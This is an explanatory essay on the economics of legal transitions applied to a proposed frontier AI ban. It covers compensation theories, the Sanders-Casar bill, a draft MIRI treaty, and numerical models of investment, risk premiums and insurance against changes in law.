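# Whether and how to compensate losers from a frontier AI ban: the economics of legal transitions

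## What the designer of a ban must decide, and who stands to lose

A legal transition is a change from one legal rule to another, with the gains and losses it brings to people who acted under the old rule. Outlawing a pesticide is one example, and ending a tax deduction is another. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1960s over what, if anything, the state owes people whom such a change leaves poorer. A frontier AI ban would forbid training or deploying AI above a stated level of computing power or capability, while leaving AI below that level lawful. It would raise the same question, because companies have spent very large sums expecting to be allowed to build the systems it would forbid.

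Almost any change of law leaves losers among past investors. People rely on the current rules when they buy long-lived assets such as a factory, a licence or professional training, and the prices they pay reflect those rules. When a rule changes, the price changes too, and whoever holds the asset at that moment bears the loss. Someone who sold a factory a year earlier keeps the full price, while the buyer can't get back what they paid. There are usually winners too, such as the makers of whatever the law still allows, but they seldom pay the state any of their gains.

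Transition relief is anything that softens the losses. It comes in four main forms:

- Compensation is money that the state pays to those who lose by a change of law. Britain paid owners for the handguns they surrendered after it banned most handguns in 1997.
- Grandfathering exempts assets or activities that existed before a set date. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal emission standards for new power plants that existing plants largely escaped.
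- A phase-in applies the new rule in steps, by date, by size of actor or by type of activity. The Montreal Protocol cut the production of ozone-destroying chemicals in stages over many years.
- A delayed start leaves the old rule in force for a while after the decision. The Eighteenth Amendment gave American brewers a year between its ratification and the start of Prohibition.

To any of these a legislator can attach a cut-off date, after which new investment no longer qualifies for relief.

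### Before the event and after it

Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a computing cluster for training frontier models, and a ban leaves the cluster worth $40 million in its best lawful use. Once that has happened, compensation can only shift the $60 million loss, not undo it. The company's investors bear the loss if the state pays nothing, and taxpayers bear it if the state pays in full. The arguments for shifting it are mostly about fairness and about who can bear it more easily.

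Compensation policy also affects how much gets built before a ban. When the company decides whether to buy, its directors know that a ban is possible and have some idea of how the state treats losers. If they expect full compensation, they buy as though frontier training were certain to stay lawful. If they expect none, they weigh the risk of a ban as they would the risk of a slump in demand, and may buy less or choose equipment that is easier to use for other work.

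Much of the disagreement about compensation arises because some people judge it from before the ban and others from after. An obvious weakness of judging it from before is that if nobody foresaw the ban, the prospect of payment can't have changed what anybody bought. But paying for even a complete surprise affects later behaviour, because investors in the next risky industry will see what happened to the investors in this one.

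The argument over compensation draws on three theories. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, argues that a promise to compensate losers encourages people to overinvest in activities the state is likely to ban, meaning that they invest past the point where another dollar yields a dollar of expected benefit to society. The economists Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld defend compensation as insurance for people who cannot buy cover against a change of law. Frank Michelman, also a legal scholar at Harvard, would have the state weigh the time, effort and money it takes to settle claims against the demoralization that non-payment causes, both among the losers and among everyone who comes to trust the rules less.

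### A bill in Congress

Two proposals show what a designer would have to deal with. The first is a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Sanders's office announced on 3 September 2026 that the bill was forthcoming. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, on 24 September. Some coverage, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, gives the announcement date, 3 September, as the date of introduction. The difference matters to anyone who wants to tie a cut-off date to the bill's first appearance.

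The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and separately pause work on a wider class of advanced AI. The definition of superintelligence has already changed. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows this to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters financially to investors because a system that only equals people at many tasks met the summary's definition but may not meet the later one.

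For the pause, the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its best. Assuming it achieves 40% of that in a real training run, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost around $14 million, a small sum for the industry's leaders, so the threshold would cover many models besides the very largest.

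According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training a finished model on a smaller scale to adjust it) a covered system during the pause, or deploying one that was still unreleased. The pause would start at once and have no fixed end date. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies could develop or market advanced AI only if the department had chartered them.

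The pause would not cover AI below the threshold, and the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out. A company could apparently go on selling access to a model it had already released, but it could not improve that model. But the department could order a potentially dangerous system off the internet, or require its owner to modify it or make it inoperative. According to Casar's statement in the September release, the bill would immediately halt two capabilities: developing biochemical weapons, and developing new AI in place of humans. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told reporters the bill targets the second of these, "recursive self-improvement". A laboratory that has built its research around AI systems that write and test other AI systems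 would lose that investment however little computing power it used.

Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets used in the violation. The sponsors also mention a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

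Forfeiture of this kind falls on people who break the new law, unlike a transition loss, which falls on people who obey it. No theory of compensation would repay the lawbreakers. A company that had lawfully built a system meeting the definition of artificial superintelligence, and still held it when the law took effect, would be an intermediate case. The new department would supervise the system's destruction, so the owner would lose the whole asset without having violated anything.

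The sponsors' one-page summary of the bill doesn't mention compensation for such an owner or any other, and neither do the press accounts. The summary is so short that the statutory text could still provide for compensation, but it is plainly not part of the sponsors' public case. In June, Sanders introduced another bill that would tax the industry rather than compensate it. A one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies would finance a sovereign wealth fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

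Neither version has become law. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Tom's Guide describes the legislation as still in committee. The Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes restraints of this sort. Casar wants Democrats to make it a top priority if they retake both chambers in the November midterm elections. Even a bill that fails affects compensation claims, because a company that orders chips while these bills are in committee can hardly claim later that a ban was unthinkable. It can still claim that a ban looked unlikely, which is a better argument for some kinds of relief than for others.

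### A draft treaty

The second proposal is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would cap training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. On the assumptions above, ten thousand H100s would reach that cap in about three days.

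The larger difference is in how the draft treats hardware. Countries that joined would have 120 days to declare their AI chips and bring them together at sites where inspectors can monitor their use. Private companies could continue to own the monitored chips. The draft also gives countries the option of adopting the full restrictions in stages.

The two proposals would hurt somewhat different people. The American pause mainly restricts large training runs, so a company that never trains anything near 10^25 operations could largely ignore it. MIRI's draft applies to the owners of AI chips, whatever they use them for. A firm that has only run weather simulations on its chips might have to ship them elsewhere and let inspectors watch the work. It would still own the chips, but it would lose some money and privacy.

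### What investors would have at stake

A ban exposes seven kinds of asset to loss. The loss on each is its value under the old rule minus its value in the best use the new rule allows, so the table's second column matters as much as its third.

| Asset | What could go to lawful use | What the owner would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running released models, training below the ceiling, scientific computing | The extra value that frontier training gave to large clusters; under MIRI's draft, also the cost of moving and monitoring |
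| Data centres | The same work, and ordinary cloud services | Money sunk in half-built sites and in power supply sized for very large training runs |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | Models already released, while the law lets them run | The use of unreleased models, future improvements, and everything if the law orders destruction |
| Company shares | A claim on the lawful part of the business | The part of the price that rested on future frontier models |
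| Employee equity | The same claim, for staff who have earned their shares | The same fall, but often on a large part of one household's savings |
| Loans | Repayment out of lawful revenue | Whatever the borrower can no longer repay and the collateral no longer covers |
| Supply contracts for chips, power or computing time | Resale to lawful users | Cancelled orders for the seller, or payments for unusable capacity for the buyer, depending on the terms |

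The best single figure for scale covers only the first few rows. In a report on an earlier Sanders bill against the construction of AI data centres, Gizmodo cited a CNBC estimate that the big technology companies would together spend at least $700 billion on AI infrastructure and development in 2026. This is one year's spending and should not be read as the cost of a ban. Much of the money buys equipment that can serve customers with existing models, and the figure does not separate this from equipment for training. If a tenth of the spending had no worthwhile lawful use, the loss on one year's investment would be $70 billion. If half had none, it would be $350 billion. The loss depends on this fraction, which a designer budgeting for compensation would have to estimate asset by asset.

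Even chips, which look like the easiest case because those that train models can also run them, would lose value under a ban. Their owners would all switch to running models at the same time, and the extra capacity would push down the rent each chip earns. A valuation at pre-ban prices would therefore understate the loss, by an amount that depends on how fast demand for running models grows.

Weights are a harder case. A finished but unreleased model may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in computing time, and under the American pause it would earn nothing from customers until the department's rules allowed its release. By then it might be out of date. A model already released could gain from the pause for a while, because no newer model could displace it. Two companies that spent the same amount could therefore fare quite differently if one launched a week before the law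 and the other had planned to launch a week after.

Another reason to take care with shares, employee equity and loans is that they are claims on the assets in the rows above them. Suppose shareholders put up $40 million of the $100 million cluster's cost and a bank lent the other $60 million. If the ban leaves the cluster worth $40 million and the company has nothing else, the bank gets back $40 million and loses $20 million, and the shareholders lose all $40 million. Together they lose $60 million, which is the value the cluster lost. A state that paid the company for the cluster, and then paid the shareholders and the bank as well, would pay twice for the same loss.

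Share prices can also fall by more than the assets cost, because they include profits that investors hoped for but had not yet earned. Whether investors deserve compensation for those profits is a separate question from whether they deserve it for the money spent on the assets.

Not everyone who holds these claims opposes a ban. Some current employees at AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke only for himself. Still, employees are in a weaker position than a pension fund with shares in a thousand firms, because an employee's wages and savings may depend on the same company, and a ban could reduce both at once.

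### The three decisions

The designer of a ban has three decisions to make, and each theory bears on all of them.

The designer must first decide how long before the ban to announce it, and from what date new investment is at the investor's own risk. The American bill was public knowledge for twenty days before Sanders introduced it, which was long enough to place a large order for chips.

Phasing is the choice among an immediate stop, a stop in steps, and exemptions for what already exists. The American pause stops new training immediately and in effect grandfathers released models, though its sponsors do not use that word. MIRI's proposal gives chip owners only 120 days to comply.

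Compensating means deciding whom to pay, how much and on what conditions. These choices depend on the decisions about notice and exemptions, which can shrink the losses before anyone makes a claim. What a state must pay under its constitution may also differ from what economists recommend. The Fifth Amendment requires the United States to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but a court applying it could order a payment that economists would advise against, or refuse one they would favour.

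## Testing what a promise of payment does to investment before the ban

Lawyers and legislators have long distrusted retroactive laws and accepted prospective ones. Michael Graetz, a tax scholar, attacked this distinction in a 1977 article on income tax reform and restated his conclusions in *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985). He argued that every change in economic law is retroactive in its effects, because even a law that applies only to future earnings changes the price of assets people already own. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays evenly over thirty years. A new tax that starts after the first year, and isn't backdated, still applies to twenty-nine of the thirty years' returns. A ban on future training runs would likewise reduce the returns on a cluster bought last year.

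Graetz also rejected the most common argument for relief, that people relied on the old rule. He argued that they expect protection largely because Congress has usually given it, so their expectation can't justify giving it. In 1985 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee that writes tax law, said nobody should be "penalized tomorrow for doing something that's perfectly permissible today". Such promises lead people to expect relief, and the next group of losers will cite that expectation as a reason to get it.

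Some economists, including Martin Feldstein, held that fear of changes in the law is inefficient because it makes people take wasteful precautions. Graetz replied that people face the same uncertainty in markets. A new technology can destroy the value of a factory as thoroughly as a statute can, and economists don't call that loss inefficient. He still thought the state should sometimes help, usually depending on the size of the loss, and for large losses he often preferred a delay or a phase-in to grandfathering. He assumed that the law was fairly general and not designed to hurt a political minority, which fits a tax on millions of people better than a ban aimed at a handful of companies.

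### Why relief leads to overinvestment

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, turned the comparison with markets into a general argument against relief. Losing a dollar is the same to an investor whether the cause is a competitor, a storm or Congress. Governments normally let markets balance protection from risk against the incentive to avoid it, and Kaplow argued that this seems more efficient for the risk of legal change too.

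In the 2003 essay, Kaplow explains the incentive using the example of floods. If people who build on a flood plain bear the losses from flooding themselves, they build less there as the risk rises. If the government will cover the damage, they keep the profits from years without floods while taxpayers bear the losses, so they build too much. The same reasoning applies when the state may ban a product on learning that it is harmful. Manufacturers who expect no relief will invest less the more likely the product is to prove harmful, as society would want. A promise of relief removes that restraint. Kaplow adds that people who dislike the risk can spread it or insure against it privately, a claim that needs to be tested separately.

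The argument also applies to companies that gain from a ban, such as those that make smaller, lawful AI systems. On Kaplow's reasoning, if these companies expected their gains to be taxed to compensate the losers, they would invest too little in products that become more valuable under a ban, even though the tax would look fair once the ban was in place.

Kaplow explicitly assumes that investors know the policy on relief in advance and that the government sticks to it. He also assumes that the reform is good and that the promise of relief doesn't affect whether the government adopts it. Finally, he assumes that the only flaw in the market for risk is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Some readers took the 1986 article as a flat recommendation never to pay. Kaplow later denied that this was his purpose, though he blamed some of the misreading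 on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

### The model behind the result

Two years before Kaplow's article, Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and a third economist, Perry Shapiro, had published a similar result about land that the state may take for a public project. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, restate their model in a few lines. The owner spends x on improvements before knowing whether the state will take the land. With probability p the state takes it and the improvements are lost. Otherwise the owner keeps land worth V(x). Society does best if the owner goes on spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected value:

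(1 − p)V′(x) = 1

Here V′(x) is the extra value that one more dollar produces. An owner who expects compensation of C(x) goes on spending until

(1 − p)V′(x) + pC′(x) = 1

where C′(x) is the extra compensation that one more dollar brings. The two conditions agree only if C′(x) is zero. Paying nothing satisfies this, but so does any lump-sum payment, meaning one whose size does not depend on how much the recipient invested. The model is therefore an argument against compensation that grows with investment, and people sometimes mistake it for an argument against all compensation.

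Blume and Rubinfeld also argued for compensation in a 1984 article, on the grounds that owners bear risk. Kaplow points out that the three-author model largely leaves out risk, the two-author article plays down incentives, and neither weighs risk and incentives together.

### The result in numbers

Suppose an AI developer invests x billion dollars in equipment that is useful only for frontier training. The equipment yields 8√x billion dollars if there is no ban and nothing if there is one. The square root means that each additional billion invested adds less than the one before. The chance of a ban is 0.25. These figures are invented.

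The expected return is 0.75 × 8√x, or 6√x, so the expected surplus is 6√x − x. Investing another $1 billion adds about $3/√x billion to the expected return. That equals the added cost when √x is 3, so the efficient investment is $9 billion, which gives an expected return of $18 billion and an expected surplus of $9 billion. A developer who expects no compensation from the state maximizes the same surplus, and so also invests $9 billion.

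If the state promises to make up the full lost value, the developer receives 8√x whether or not there is a ban, so it invests 16 billion, the point where the marginal return, 4/√x, equals 1. For society, the last 7 billion of that investment adds 8 billion to the return if there is no ban and nothing if there is. Its expected return is therefore only 6 billion, and the expected surplus falls from 9 billion to 8 billion.

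Refunding a developer's costs after a ban costs taxpayers half as much as paying the full value, but it does the same damage because it leads to the same investment. A developer who will get the money back loses nothing from a ban, so it chooses the investment that pays best if there is no ban, which is again 16.

| What the state promises to pay after a ban | Investment | Developer's expected profit | Taxpayers' expected payment | Surplus |
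|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half the lost value | 12.25 | 12.25 | 3.5 | 8.75 |
| A refund of cost | 16 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| The full lost value | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| A fixed sum of 24 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The surplus is the developer's expected profit minus what taxpayers expect to pay. It leaves out the ban's value, which in this model doesn't depend on how much the developer invested.

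The fixed sum in the last row is 24 because an investment of 9 would have been worth that much without a ban. A developer who invests 9 is fully compensated, but buying another chip would not raise the payment, so the developer has no reason to invest more. In *Compensation for Takings*, Blume and Rubinfeld (1998) argue that the form of payment should depend on how far owners can influence the measurement of their compensation. Developers can easily influence a payment based on chips installed or dollars spent. Kaplow describes a flood policy that avoids this problem by paying according to how high the water rises, whatever the damage to the policyholder's house.

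Lump-sum payments are harder to arrange than they appear in the table. The state has to set the amount without regard to what each developer spent in response to the promise. If every developer gets the same sum, a small one may receive far more than it lost. A promise of $24 billion per developer would also tempt people to set up new developers, even if it did not affect what each one spends.

The example overstates the distortion because it ignores the value chips would keep after a ban. If the developer could recover 40 cents on each dollar through lawful use, the efficient investment would be about 11.1, and a promise to cover the whole loss would still raise it to 16. But the surplus would fall only from 10 to 9.6. Compensation therefore distorts investment less when assets are easy to reuse than when they are specialised.

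### Charging for harm done before the ban

The example so far assumes that investment harms nobody while it is lawful. If each dollar invested before the ban instead causes an expected 50 cents of harm to outsiders, the surplus becomes 6√x − 1.5x, which reaches its maximum of 6 at an investment of 4. A developer who expects no compensation still invests 9, because outsiders bear the harm, and the surplus is 4.5. A developer promised full payment invests 16, and the surplus is zero. The promise now reduces the surplus by 4.5, compared with 1 when investment was harmless, and even without the promise, investment is more than twice what it should be.

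Investment falls to 4 only if the developer expects to pay for the harm. A charge of 50 cents on each dollar as it is spent would do this, but the state may not learn of the harm until later, and then it has to charge for money already spent. Kaplow argues that if a product was always dangerous and the regulator didn't know, efficiency can require the state to apply the reform retroactively, for example through legal liability or a tax for harm already done. This works even if producers are unsure of the danger. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that the product is harmful, they expect to pay with that probability and produce less. They also have a reason to investigate the danger early and look for ways to reduce it.

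The right charge depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose each dollar invested causes $2 of harm, but only in the one case in four where the technology proves dangerous and the state bans it. The expected harm is then 50 cents, and charging the developer for the actual harm after the ban reduces investment to 4. But if each dollar causes 50 cents of harm whether or not there is a ban, a 50-cent charge collected only after a ban is too small, because the developer expects to pay it only a quarter of the time and invests about 7.1. The state would have to charge four times the harm after a ban, or charge from the start.

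In either case, a developer who had invested 4 would owe 8 after a ban, just when its equipment had become worthless. This bill would not fully deter developers who could escape it through bankruptcy, so a charge collected early, or backed by money already set aside, would work better than a bill sent afterwards.

Kaplow limits the argument to reforms that respond to new information about an existing danger. He contrasts them with reforms that respond to changed circumstances, such as a ban on a product that interferes electronically with a technology invented later. The product did no harm before that technology existed, so a ban from the date when the harm begins is enough, and a charge on earlier sales would only discourage harmless production.

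Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly on either side. If the ban is meant to stop some future system from escaping human control, the models trained so far have not caused that harm, and the case for charging their developers is weak. The case is stronger for damage that existing models have already done, for instance by helping criminals commit fraud. Earlier models may also have added to the future danger if competitors learned from them how to build the next ones. Charging for that contribution would require an estimate of its size, and it can't be measured the way chemical pollution can.

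### When a larger investment makes a ban less likely

The model assumes that a developer can't affect the chance of a ban. Miceli and Segerson show that it can if a well-meaning government bans an activity only when the benefit exceeds the value the ban would destroy. A larger investment then makes a ban less likely, so a developer who expects no compensation has a reason to overinvest. Suppose the chance of a ban in the example is 25% at an investment of 9 billion and falls by half a percentage point with each extra billion. The developer would then invest about 12.9 billion.

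The proposed solution is a fixed sum equal to the value of the efficient investment, which is 24 in the example. A developer that has invested 9 is then equally well off with or without a ban, so it gains nothing by making itself harder to ban. Zero compensation no longer gives the efficient result.

Kaplow doubts that this matters much, for two reasons. Overbuilding makes the loss larger if the ban comes anyway, and regulation usually applies to whole classes of activity, so one investor's spending is unlikely to change the decision. The second reason is weaker for frontier AI than for land, because a few companies do much of the spending. Legislators might well hesitate to shut down an industry once pension funds and power suppliers depend on it. Still, any protection resulting from one developer's spending would also benefit its rivals, which reduces its incentive to overbuild.

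### Whether investors can foresee the ban

Refusing to pay affects investment only through the investors' own estimate of the risk. If the true chance of a ban is 25%, a developer who thinks a ban impossible invests 16, the same as if the state had promised full compensation. One who puts the chance at 5% invests about 14.4, and the surplus is 8.4. Overestimating the risk also lowers the surplus. A developer who puts the chance at 50% invests only 4, and the surplus is 8, the same as under full compensation. Refusing to pay therefore produces a larger surplus than full payment as long as the developer's estimate is between zero and 50%. Above 50%, a promise of payment would do better, because it would stop an exaggerated fear of a ban from reducing investment.

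AI developers seem more likely to underestimate the chance of a ban than to overestimate it, if only because people who expect a ban are less inclined to build frontier models. Refusing to pay would then achieve less than the theory predicts, though in this model it would still do no worse than paying.

Investors must also guess what the ban will cover. The legal scholar Adler builds much of his criticism in *Legal Transitions* on this difficulty. For the sake of argument, he accepts Kaplow's view that officials should judge a transition rule by its effects on people's welfare. He then imagines a regulator who keeps a list of prohibited foods and drugs. She can apply changes only to later sales, or she can also fine companies for earlier sales of products she has since prohibited. The threat of fines makes companies try to guess the next list and obey it early. If they guess wrong, they may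 withdraw harmless products and go on selling dangerous ones. Even rational companies can guess wrong, because people who start from different beliefs can expect different rules from the same evidence. Adler concludes that nobody can say in general whether retroactive rules give better incentives than prospective ones.

He is writing about fines, which are harsher than withholding compensation, but both rely on investors' foresight. The bill from Sanders and Casar shows how easily an investor could foresee a ban but misjudge what it would cover. A developer who expected a limit on computing power might have moved money from large training runs into small systems that automate AI research, but the bill would halt such research at any scale.

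Adler also raises a more radical doubt, that there may be no fact about which outcome is better overall when one rule leaves some people richer and another leaves other people safer. A planner who cared only about total welfare could then choose between the transition rules at random. Adler admits that the same doubt applies to clean air laws and workplace safety rules, so it is hardly specific to Kaplow. It would apply equally to the decision to ban frontier AI.

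### If the ban is a mistake

Many people think a frontier AI ban would be a mistake. If they are right, discouraging investment beforehand could deprive the public of useful systems while they are still lawful, and Kaplow agrees that this would be a harm. But part of his argument still holds, because even a mistaken ban would destroy the value of some capital, just as a new road destroys the buildings in its path even if the road was a bad idea. It is better if less of that capital exists when the ban takes effect.

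The same holds in the example, where the efficient investment of 9 depends on the chance that the equipment will become worthless, not on whether the ban is wise. An opponent of the ban could accept that figure, provided that 8√x measures the systems' full value to society. The retroactive charge, however, makes sense only if the investment did harm. Someone unsure whether a ban is wise therefore has more reason to withhold compensation than to impose the charge.

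Kaplow considers it farfetched to give relief only when the ban is a mistake, since a government that could recognise the mistake could avoid making it.

### Rivalry between developers

Kaplow's conclusion also requires that developers invest the right amount when nobody promises them compensation. Competition may prevent this. A developer that finishes a model first gains partly by taking customers from its rivals, which doesn't benefit society. Suppose that, if there is no ban, each dollar invested brings the developer 20 cents from rivals' customers on top of the 8√x. Without compensation it invests about 12.5, and the surplus is 8.7. With a promise of full payment it invests 25, and the surplus falls to 5. The promise therefore reduces the surplus by about 3.7, compared with 1 in the absence of rivalry, but rivalry also makes developers invest too much even without compensation.

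Competition can work the other way. Developers publish methods that others copy, and customers often get more from a model than they pay for. If each dollar brings 20 cents to outsiders instead, the efficient investment is about 12.5. A developer who expects no compensation stops at 9, for a surplus of 10.35. One who expects full compensation invests 16, for a surplus of 10.4. The promise of payment is now very slightly the better policy, because it acts as a subsidy for something that would otherwise get too little money. (A direct research subsidy would do this more precisely.)

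So two people can accept all of Kaplow's reasoning and still disagree about compensation, because one thinks developers invest too much as they race each other and the other thinks they invest too little because much of the benefit goes to others. Supporters of a ban will mostly think developers are racing, which gives them a further reason to oppose payments that grow with investment.

### Doubts from one of the model's authors

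In *Taking the Castle*, Perry Shapiro (2002) still considers the logic of the 1984 result correct but has come to doubt that anyone could put it into practice. He thinks zero compensation is infeasible in a democracy because people find it grossly unfair that a few landowners should bear the cost of a project that benefits everyone. He also thinks the model's assumptions rarely hold. In the model, the government passively takes land when some outside event occurs, with a known probability, whereas real agencies have interests of their own.

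Shapiro illustrates the conflict with a developer named Haas, who paid about $1.6 million for land in San Francisco after the city gave initial approval for an apartment building. Neighbours protested, the city imposed a height limit, and the land lost much of its value. Shapiro, like most people, sympathises with Haas, but he asks whether the price already allowed for the risk, since the land might have cost $2 million with a guarantee against new limits. Similarly, if the price of an AI company's shares today reflects a real chance of a ban, buyers get a discount for taking that risk, and compensation would pay them for it a second time.

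A government may find it hard to keep to this view once people have lost money. Shapiro borrows an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Everyone may agree beforehand that paying for flood damage encourages building on flood plains, but after a flood it seems heartless to refuse. Kaplow recognises the difficulty and says investors will eventually ignore a government that says it won't pay but always does. He suggests that constitutional rules or strong social norms might hold a government to its policy, but doesn't give details. In the numerical example, investment stays at 16 if nobody believes the government will refuse to pay. A government that expects to give way might do better to promise a fixed sum and keep its word.

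Shapiro also worries that owners facing an uncompensated loss will spend money on lobbying, lawsuits and publicity to prevent it, and that this spending produces nothing. In the example, full compensation wastes 1 through overinvestment. An uncompensated developer with 9 invested faces a one-in-four chance of losing 24, so it would pay up to 6 to remove that risk. If it spent more than 1 on fighting the ban, refusing compensation would cost society more than compensating in full. A fixed sum of 24 would remove the motive to fight the ban, though developers would then have reason to lobby over the size of the sum.

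Shapiro proposes paying owners whose land is taken for a road what the land would have been worth if it had not been taken and had gained value from the road. That price comes from similar plots nearby. He limits the proposal to projects whose whole benefit shows up in land values, so it can't simply be applied to AI. A ban would benefit the public at large, and no surviving company would be similar enough to a banned one to use as a basis for the price.

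Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, challenges the 1984 result on different grounds, arguing that landowners invest efficiently under any compensation rule. In the example, the state can get efficient investment by promising full payment but taxing the developer in advance by the amount it expects to pay, a quarter of 8√x. The developer's expected profit is then 8√x − 2√x − x = 6√x − x, and it invests 9. This works because the tax rises with the developer's own investment. If the money comes from general taxation, the developer bears almost none of the extra cost it creates and invests close to 16 again.

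## Testing whether the losers need the state as insurer

Kaplow argues against relief on the assumption that people who dislike the risk of a ban can spread it or insure against it without the state's help. Blume and Rubinfeld doubted this in their 1984 article on owners whose land loses value when a government restricts its use. These owners insure their houses against fire because they would rather pay a small, certain sum than risk a large loss. They would presumably buy cover against regulation for the same reason, but often nobody sells it. Blume and Rubinfeld proposed that the state act as the insurer by compensating owners after the loss.

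Blume and Rubinfeld did not want the state to pay every owner. Compensation is expensive to administer and encourages overinvestment, so it is worthwhile only where it relieves people of a serious risk. They thought the case for paying was strongest where the possible loss is large relative to the owner's wealth. Miceli and Segerson write in their literature survey, *Takings* (1998), that the condition is that owners are very risk-averse and face large losses.

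### What it costs to bear the risk

The risk premium is the amount a person would pay, beyond the expected loss, to eliminate a risk. Calculating it requires an assumption about how much an extra dollar matters to people at different levels of wealth. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one starts with $100,000 or $10 million.

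Suppose an AI company's employee has $1 million, of which $800,000 is in her employer's shares. There is a 25% chance of a ban that would make the shares worthless. Her expected wealth is $800,000. Her expected utility is

0.75 × ln(1,000,000) + 0.25 × ln(200,000) = ln(669,000), approximately

so she would be equally happy with a certain $669,000. The difference between $800,000 and $669,000, about $131,000, is her risk premium. She would pay up to $331,000 for a policy that replaced her lost shares, even though it would pay out only $200,000 on average.

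An investor who also has $1 million, but only 2% of it exposed to the ban, has an expected loss of $5,000 and a risk premium of about $38. He would pay at most $5,038 for full cover, which leaves an insurer little to cover its own costs. Though his possible loss is a fortieth of the employee's, his risk premium is less than a three-thousandth of hers. For small losses, the risk premium is roughly ½p(1 − p)L²/w, where p is the chance of the loss, L its size and w the person's wealth. Doubling the loss therefore quadruples the risk premium, which is why Blume and Rubinfeld compare the loss with the owner's wealth.

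| Share of $1 million lost in a ban | Expected loss | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $38 |
| 10% | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $50,000 | $4,300 |
| 50% | $125,000 | $34,100 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $131,300 |

Insurance is valuable because it spreads a loss. If forty investors like the one above each took an equal share of the employee's risk, their risk premiums would total only about $1,500. A state that compensates her from general taxation spreads the loss across even more people.

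The figures also depend on how much people dislike risk. Economists often measure this on a scale where logarithmic utility is 1. At 3, the employee's premium rises to about $422,000. The investor's rises to about $115, so a more cautious investor would still gain very little from compensation.

Partial compensation achieves most of the benefit. If the state promised the employee half her loss, her risk premium would fall by 85%, from $131,000 to about $20,000. In the earlier example of the AI developer, promising half the lost value reduced the surplus by $0.25 billion, compared with $1 billion for full payment. The second half of a payment therefore adds less protection than the first half and distorts investment more.

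### Why insurers sell so little cover

Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, found that insurance against changes in the law was mostly unavailable. He looked at what large insurers advertise, read the standard textbooks and asked insurance specialists.

Blume and Rubinfeld's explanation, as Shavell recounts it, is moral hazard. A landowner with insurance has less reason to go to a zoning hearing and argue against a restriction. Shavell accepts this for a single plot of land but doubts that it extends to general laws, because one fisherman's insurance would hardly affect the chance of a fishing ban. In the case of frontier AI, one employee's insurance wouldn't change what Congress does, but if a leading developer stopped lobbying because it was insured, a ban might become more likely. A developer could also provoke a ban by releasing a dangerous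 system, so an insurer would have more reason to refuse coverage to the company than to its staff.

Insurers also worry about adverse selection, which occurs when the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy and the insurer can't identify them. The price rises to cover their claims, and safer customers leave. Shavell considers this unlikely for insurance against a specific law, since everyone covered faces the same chance that it will pass. But a buyer could know more than the insurer about that chance. A developer might learn from its own tests, months before legislators do, that a new model is alarming. It would also know better than the insurer how much of its equipment it could repurpose.

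Shavell's main explanation is that a change in the law hits all policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against car theft to 40,000 owners, each with a 1% risk of theft each year. It can safely hold only $12 million in reserve, because the thefts won't all happen in the same year. If it sells $1 billion of cover against a law with a 1% chance of passing each year, it needs the full $1 billion in reserve. At a financing cost of 4% a year, those reserves cost $40 million, while the expected payout is only $10 million. To cover both, the insurer would have to charge $50 million a year, five times the expected payout.

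This explanation works better for an unlikely ban than for a likely one. With a 1% chance of a ban in the coming year, the employee would pay at most about 2 cents per dollar of cover. The insurer's reserves alone would cost 4 cents, so she wouldn't buy. If the chance were 25%, the reserves would still cost 4 cents, bringing the price to 29 cents, and she would pay up to 41. The insurer would also charge for the risk of losing all its reserves, but the 12-cent difference would leave room for a deal.

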